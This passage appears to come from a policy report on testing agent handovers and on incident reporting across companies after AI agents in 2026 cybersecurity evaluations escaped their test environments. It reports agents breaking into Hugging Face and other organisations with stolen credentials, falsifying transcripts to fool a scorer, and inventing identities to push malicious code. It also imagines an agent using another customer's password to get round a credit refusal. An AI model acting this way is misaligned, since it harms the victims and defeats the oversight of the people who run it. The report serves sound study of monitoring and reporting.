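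The joinery could get part of the benefit at almost no cost. The owner could put her own reference number on every order and, before changing agents, phone the merchants about any orders that haven't had a reply. This would prevent the duplicate oak order in a planned handover, but it wouldn't protect her from a crash at two in the morning or from an agent that keeps ordering after she has told it to stop.

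### Tests that would show whether it works

Majid proposes 13 tests. One changes the delivery address after approval, and another crashes the host before, during and after sending. The most relevant test loses a reply, replaces the runtime and has the new runtime propose equivalent work under a new key. Majid wants at least two hosts and two runtimes from independent developers, because two adapters built on the same code could share the same mistake. The tests must also include ordinary work that succeeds, since a runtime that refused every request would pass most of the safety tests.

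Hand-written tests aren't enough. Shaw found the large-number defect only by generating 1,360 extra cases. Shaw also made small deliberate changes to the code that evaluates policies, and 25% of the altered versions that could run passed every test, though some of those changes may have been harmless. Waghmare and Sufi switched off five safety mechanisms and their existing tests detected each change, but they had chosen the five themselves.

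The tests should judge success from the merchant's records, because an agent may report success after placing two orders instead of one. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents EffectMatch, a program that compares the changes an action made with those a person had approved. On twelve business tasks, it accepted every correct run and rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

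Li's simulator would suit a first experiment, because it keeps its own ledger of effects and works with any agent that supports MCP. An experimenter could cut the connection after an order, switch to another company's model, and compare three conditions: a new agent with no record, one with a written list of unresolved orders, and one behind a host. If the written list prevented nearly as many duplicate orders as the host did, most small firms could do without a host. The experimenter would need about 300 independent handovers without a duplicate to conclude with 95% confidence that the duplicate rate was below 1%.

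The same experiment should measure how long holds delay legitimate orders. If a joinery's fitters are waiting for glue, an all-day hold could easily cost more than a second load of oak.

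## The Hugging Face intrusion and the reporting of incidents across companies

A company that hosts AI agents records what each customer's agents do. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim can't read that record, and whoever runs the agent may not know there is a victim. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The two companies took about a week to discover that they were investigating the same event.

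### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped through a flaw in an internal server, then used passwords they found online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat on the test. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion.

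Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible. The OpenAI column below comes from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
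|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test were probing its internal network and leaving each other messages; on-call staff advised that the test could continue | Nothing; the break-in came two weeks later |
| July 5–7 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal server; staff repaired it, and testing resumed | Nothing |
| July 11–16 | Not that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | An autonomous agent had broken in and stolen credentials |
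| July 17 | Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | A customer was worried about its data |
| July 19 | A new alert led back to the same hacking test | No connection to OpenAI yet |
| July 20 | Its agents held credentials stolen from Hugging Face | The intruder was probably OpenAI's |

The companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents almost by accident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement the next day.

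OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In May, one of its teams noticed them exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw in the server software to the company that makes it, as security teams routinely do. It had no equally clear procedure for escalating concerns about its own agents' behavior, and says it is now adding one.

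OpenAI made the model, ran the agents and held their logs, so scattered records can't be why it took so long to find the intruder. Its staff had enough information to stop the test in June but didn't treat the agents' behaviour as serious.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intruder's actions with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A company with no alternative to its hosted model would have had to do much of that work by hand.

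### What Anthropic and AISI found in their own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Part of the test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

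Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on July 27. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. These incidents would probably have stayed unknown if Anthropic hadn't looked for them. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed its intruder about a week before OpenAI did. A reporting system therefore needs reports from both victims and providers.

AISI ran its own tests and held all the logs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, on July 28. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They then searched all 122 runs and found the 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the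 maintainer refused.

AISI could investigate quickly because it had the agents' logs and didn't have to ask another company for transcripts. The logs helped less with detection. The agents began these actions on July 25, but nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, so AISI caught them through general network monitoring. The maintainer couldn't have reported the agent to AISI, because its false identities didn't reveal who was running it. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its report, and worked with GitHub to notify the users involved.

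### Who must report under the law

Most reporting duties fall on the company that developed the model. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns the AI Act's general wording into deadlines.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
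| Code of practice | Providers that have signed it | The same | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers must alert the provider | National market surveillance authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days at most, depending on the harm | In practice from December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin |
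| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new state office | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The code's deadlines run from the day a provider becomes aware that its model was involved. For OpenAI that was July 20, so a report of a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due by July 25. Foo (2026) quotes European officials as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic informed them before going public, which for OpenAI means by July 21. OpenAI told the Commission even though it isn't clear that Article 55 covers a prototype that was never on the market.

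The nine days between the first break-in and July 20 wouldn't count towards that deadline. A provider that is slow to search its logs therefore gets more time to report. The rule would work better if the countdown could also start when a victim sends the provider credible evidence.

The timing of a later filing was also unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a spring incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website and used it to pass messages. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. According to Mission Local, the public had learned of the incident from Reuters. Since August 2, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover. But The Next Web reports that the unit using these powers has 36 people.

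Mission Local reports that an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" under the state's law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

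Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the intrusion met every part of that definition. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. On August 26, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that agents had worked on falsifying their own transcripts to fool the test's automatic scorer, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified parts. California's officials had given their view 16 days before these findings were published. The case may still fall outside the definition because of the catastrophic risk requirement, but a developer can't settle such questions until it has investigated, and its legal duty to report depends on the answers.

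A simpler trigger for reporting would be unauthorised access to someone else's system. It would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and all three of Anthropic's incidents, and nobody would have to decide what a model intended. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require a simple notice at once and the details later. That seems reasonable, since OpenAI needed five weeks to publish its technical account but only a day to announce that its models were involved.

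California may change its rules. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed an earlier and stricter bill, has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). But wider reporting would do little for victims if the reports stayed with the state. The California Legislature let officials pass the reports to other parts of government but exempted them from public-records law, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't request one.

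### One agent, four companies

OpenAI's test was simpler than many commercial arrangements. Suppose the joinery's agent uses one company's model in a second company's runtime and places orders through a third company's MCP server. The timber merchant refuses an order because the joinery has reached its credit limit. The agent finds another customer's password on a public web page and orders the oak on that customer's account.

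| Company | What it may have on record | Must it report under these AI laws? | Why it might say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompts and the model's reasoning, unless it deleted them | Only if the harm is serious enough | It doesn't know whose password the agent used |
| Runtime maker | The sequence of actions | No | It regards the theft as the model's fault |
| Tool company | The order and the login | No | The login was valid |
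| Joinery | The owner's instructions and the delivery note | No, because buying timber isn't a high-risk use | The oak arrived |

The other customer eventually complains about the bill. The merchant cancels the charge, resets the password and concludes that a thief stole the old one. If the incident exposed personal data, the merchant might have to notify the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours under the GDPR. The merchant would report a stolen password and would not mention an AI agent. Fifty other businesses could have the same problem with the same model, and its provider might never learn of the pattern.

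A more serious incident could produce two reports. Suppose an employer in 2028 screens job applicants with an agent whose parts come from four companies, and it rejects everyone over 50. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the employer must alert the company that supplied the finished system, and that company must report to a national authority. The model's provider may have to report the same failure to the AI Office. The two authorities could count one fault as two, or each could assume that the other was investigating.

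If the employer had assembled the system from parts and put it into service under its own name, it could count as the provider and have to file the report itself. A small employer might not realise this. The first company to report could prevent some of the confusion by creating an incident number, naming the other companies involved and sending them the number to include in their own reports.

### What a useful report contains

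The European Commission has separate reporting templates for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing the template for general-purpose models isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to use it. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) also planned to align its monitoring with a common OECD framework where possible.

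A common reporting form would help authorities compare incidents. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched theirs through credentials, a server name and a storage account. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena, and that wouldn't have been enough to make the match. A better form would include those technical traces along with the model version, runtime, tools and deployer.

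It should also define what counts as one incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts Anthropic's three break-ins in a single entry, and AISI lists 19 actions within what it calls one incident. A regulator who counted such entries would learn little about whether agents were becoming more dangerous.

### Asking whose agent it was

Agent identifiers would tell victims whom to contact, but an agent that breaks into a system is unlikely to give its real one. Victims therefore need a way to ask providers whether the agent was theirs. Large providers could each staff a contact point, accept server names, account names and times from victims, and search their own logs within 24 hours, as telephone companies must for call tracebacks. If Hugging Face already had the OpenAI server name when it published its notice on July 16, such a search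 might have identified the intruder up to three days sooner.

Competitors could abuse these requests to learn about each other's customers. To prevent this, the provider could confirm a match only to a public authority, which would then put the two sides in touch. No such system would find a person running a published model on a private computer, because there is no provider to ask.

A search also depends on old logs. Anthropic could find an incident from April only because it still had the transcripts in July. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require companies to keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which would have been long enough in that case. Some business customers prefer their model provider to delete prompts immediately, for legitimate confidentiality reasons. They could keep the logs themselves, but the provider couldn't search them for a victim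 it had just heard about.

The falsified transcripts are a reason to keep a second record that the agent can't alter, such as a log of network traffic. Hugging Face's record of the intruder's actions served this purpose, because it came from the victim's side.

### Warning other providers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to conduct a review that no reporting law required. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents. If OpenAI had told other developers in early July that its agents were exchanging messages and taking over servers, Anthropic might have begun its review two weeks sooner.

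A provider's first warning could be private and very short, for example that agents in a hacking test have reached the internet and that others should check their own tests. Details of an unrepaired flaw can wait, because they would help attackers. Providers have commercial reasons not to alarm customers or inform rivals, and some would probably send such warnings only if the law required it. If an authority passed the warnings on without naming the provider, reporting would be less embarrassing.

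### The case for relying on a few large providers

Anthropic's review is good evidence that concentration helps oversight. One company could search 141,006 runs within two days and then change its tests everywhere. If the same runs had been spread across thousands of small firms, few of those firms would have had the staff to search them. Three companies serve about 84% of AI assistant users by the count the French inquiry used, so closer oversight of those three would reach many people. It would miss agents that use other companies' models, and some that use the three companies' models in runtimes those companies don't control.

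OpenAI also offers evidence that its own runtime makes its models safer. After the intrusion, it built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during such evaluations. It found that ChatGPT's production runtime and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. A customer who moved the model into a neutral runtime might lose some of that protection, and Arjmandi's comparison of programming results couldn't detect the loss. However, OpenAI's figure combines the effects of the runtime and the instructions, and a customer could write similar instructions herself.

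Outside evaluators now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators who already have access when something goes wrong don't have to negotiate it during the crisis.

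The scope of the METR and Redwood investigation limited it more than OpenAI's power to redact the report did. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work covered June 26 to July 13 and concentrated on the last week. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs.

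As a result, the public account of how OpenAI's staff handled the June 27 and July 5 alerts comes from OpenAI alone. The company deserves some credit for publishing facts that embarrassed it. But those alerts are the strongest evidence about whether its monitoring works, and the outside investigators didn't assess how staff responded to them. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which could compel OpenAI to answer questions the outside investigators had agreed not to ask. In terms of Burnat and Davidson's model, the review added less independent audit than its access to transcripts suggests.

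Relying on few evaluators is also a concern. METR helped investigate OpenAI's intrusion and has staff inside both companies, and Anthropic and AISI have each discussed having it review their incidents. Its staff can compare failures across companies, which no single company can do. However, if METR missed a kind of failure, several organisations could miss it too. A company that disliked METR's findings could also decline to renew its access.

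Even a well-placed evaluator sees mainly the provider's side of an incident. Someone inside OpenAI on July 16 could have read the agents' messages but not Hugging Face's security logs. Contracts for embedded evaluators could partly fix this by letting them examine how the provider handles alerts and warn an affected company directly if the provider hasn't done so within a day or two. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations its models had broken into, and an evaluator with that right might have told them sooner.
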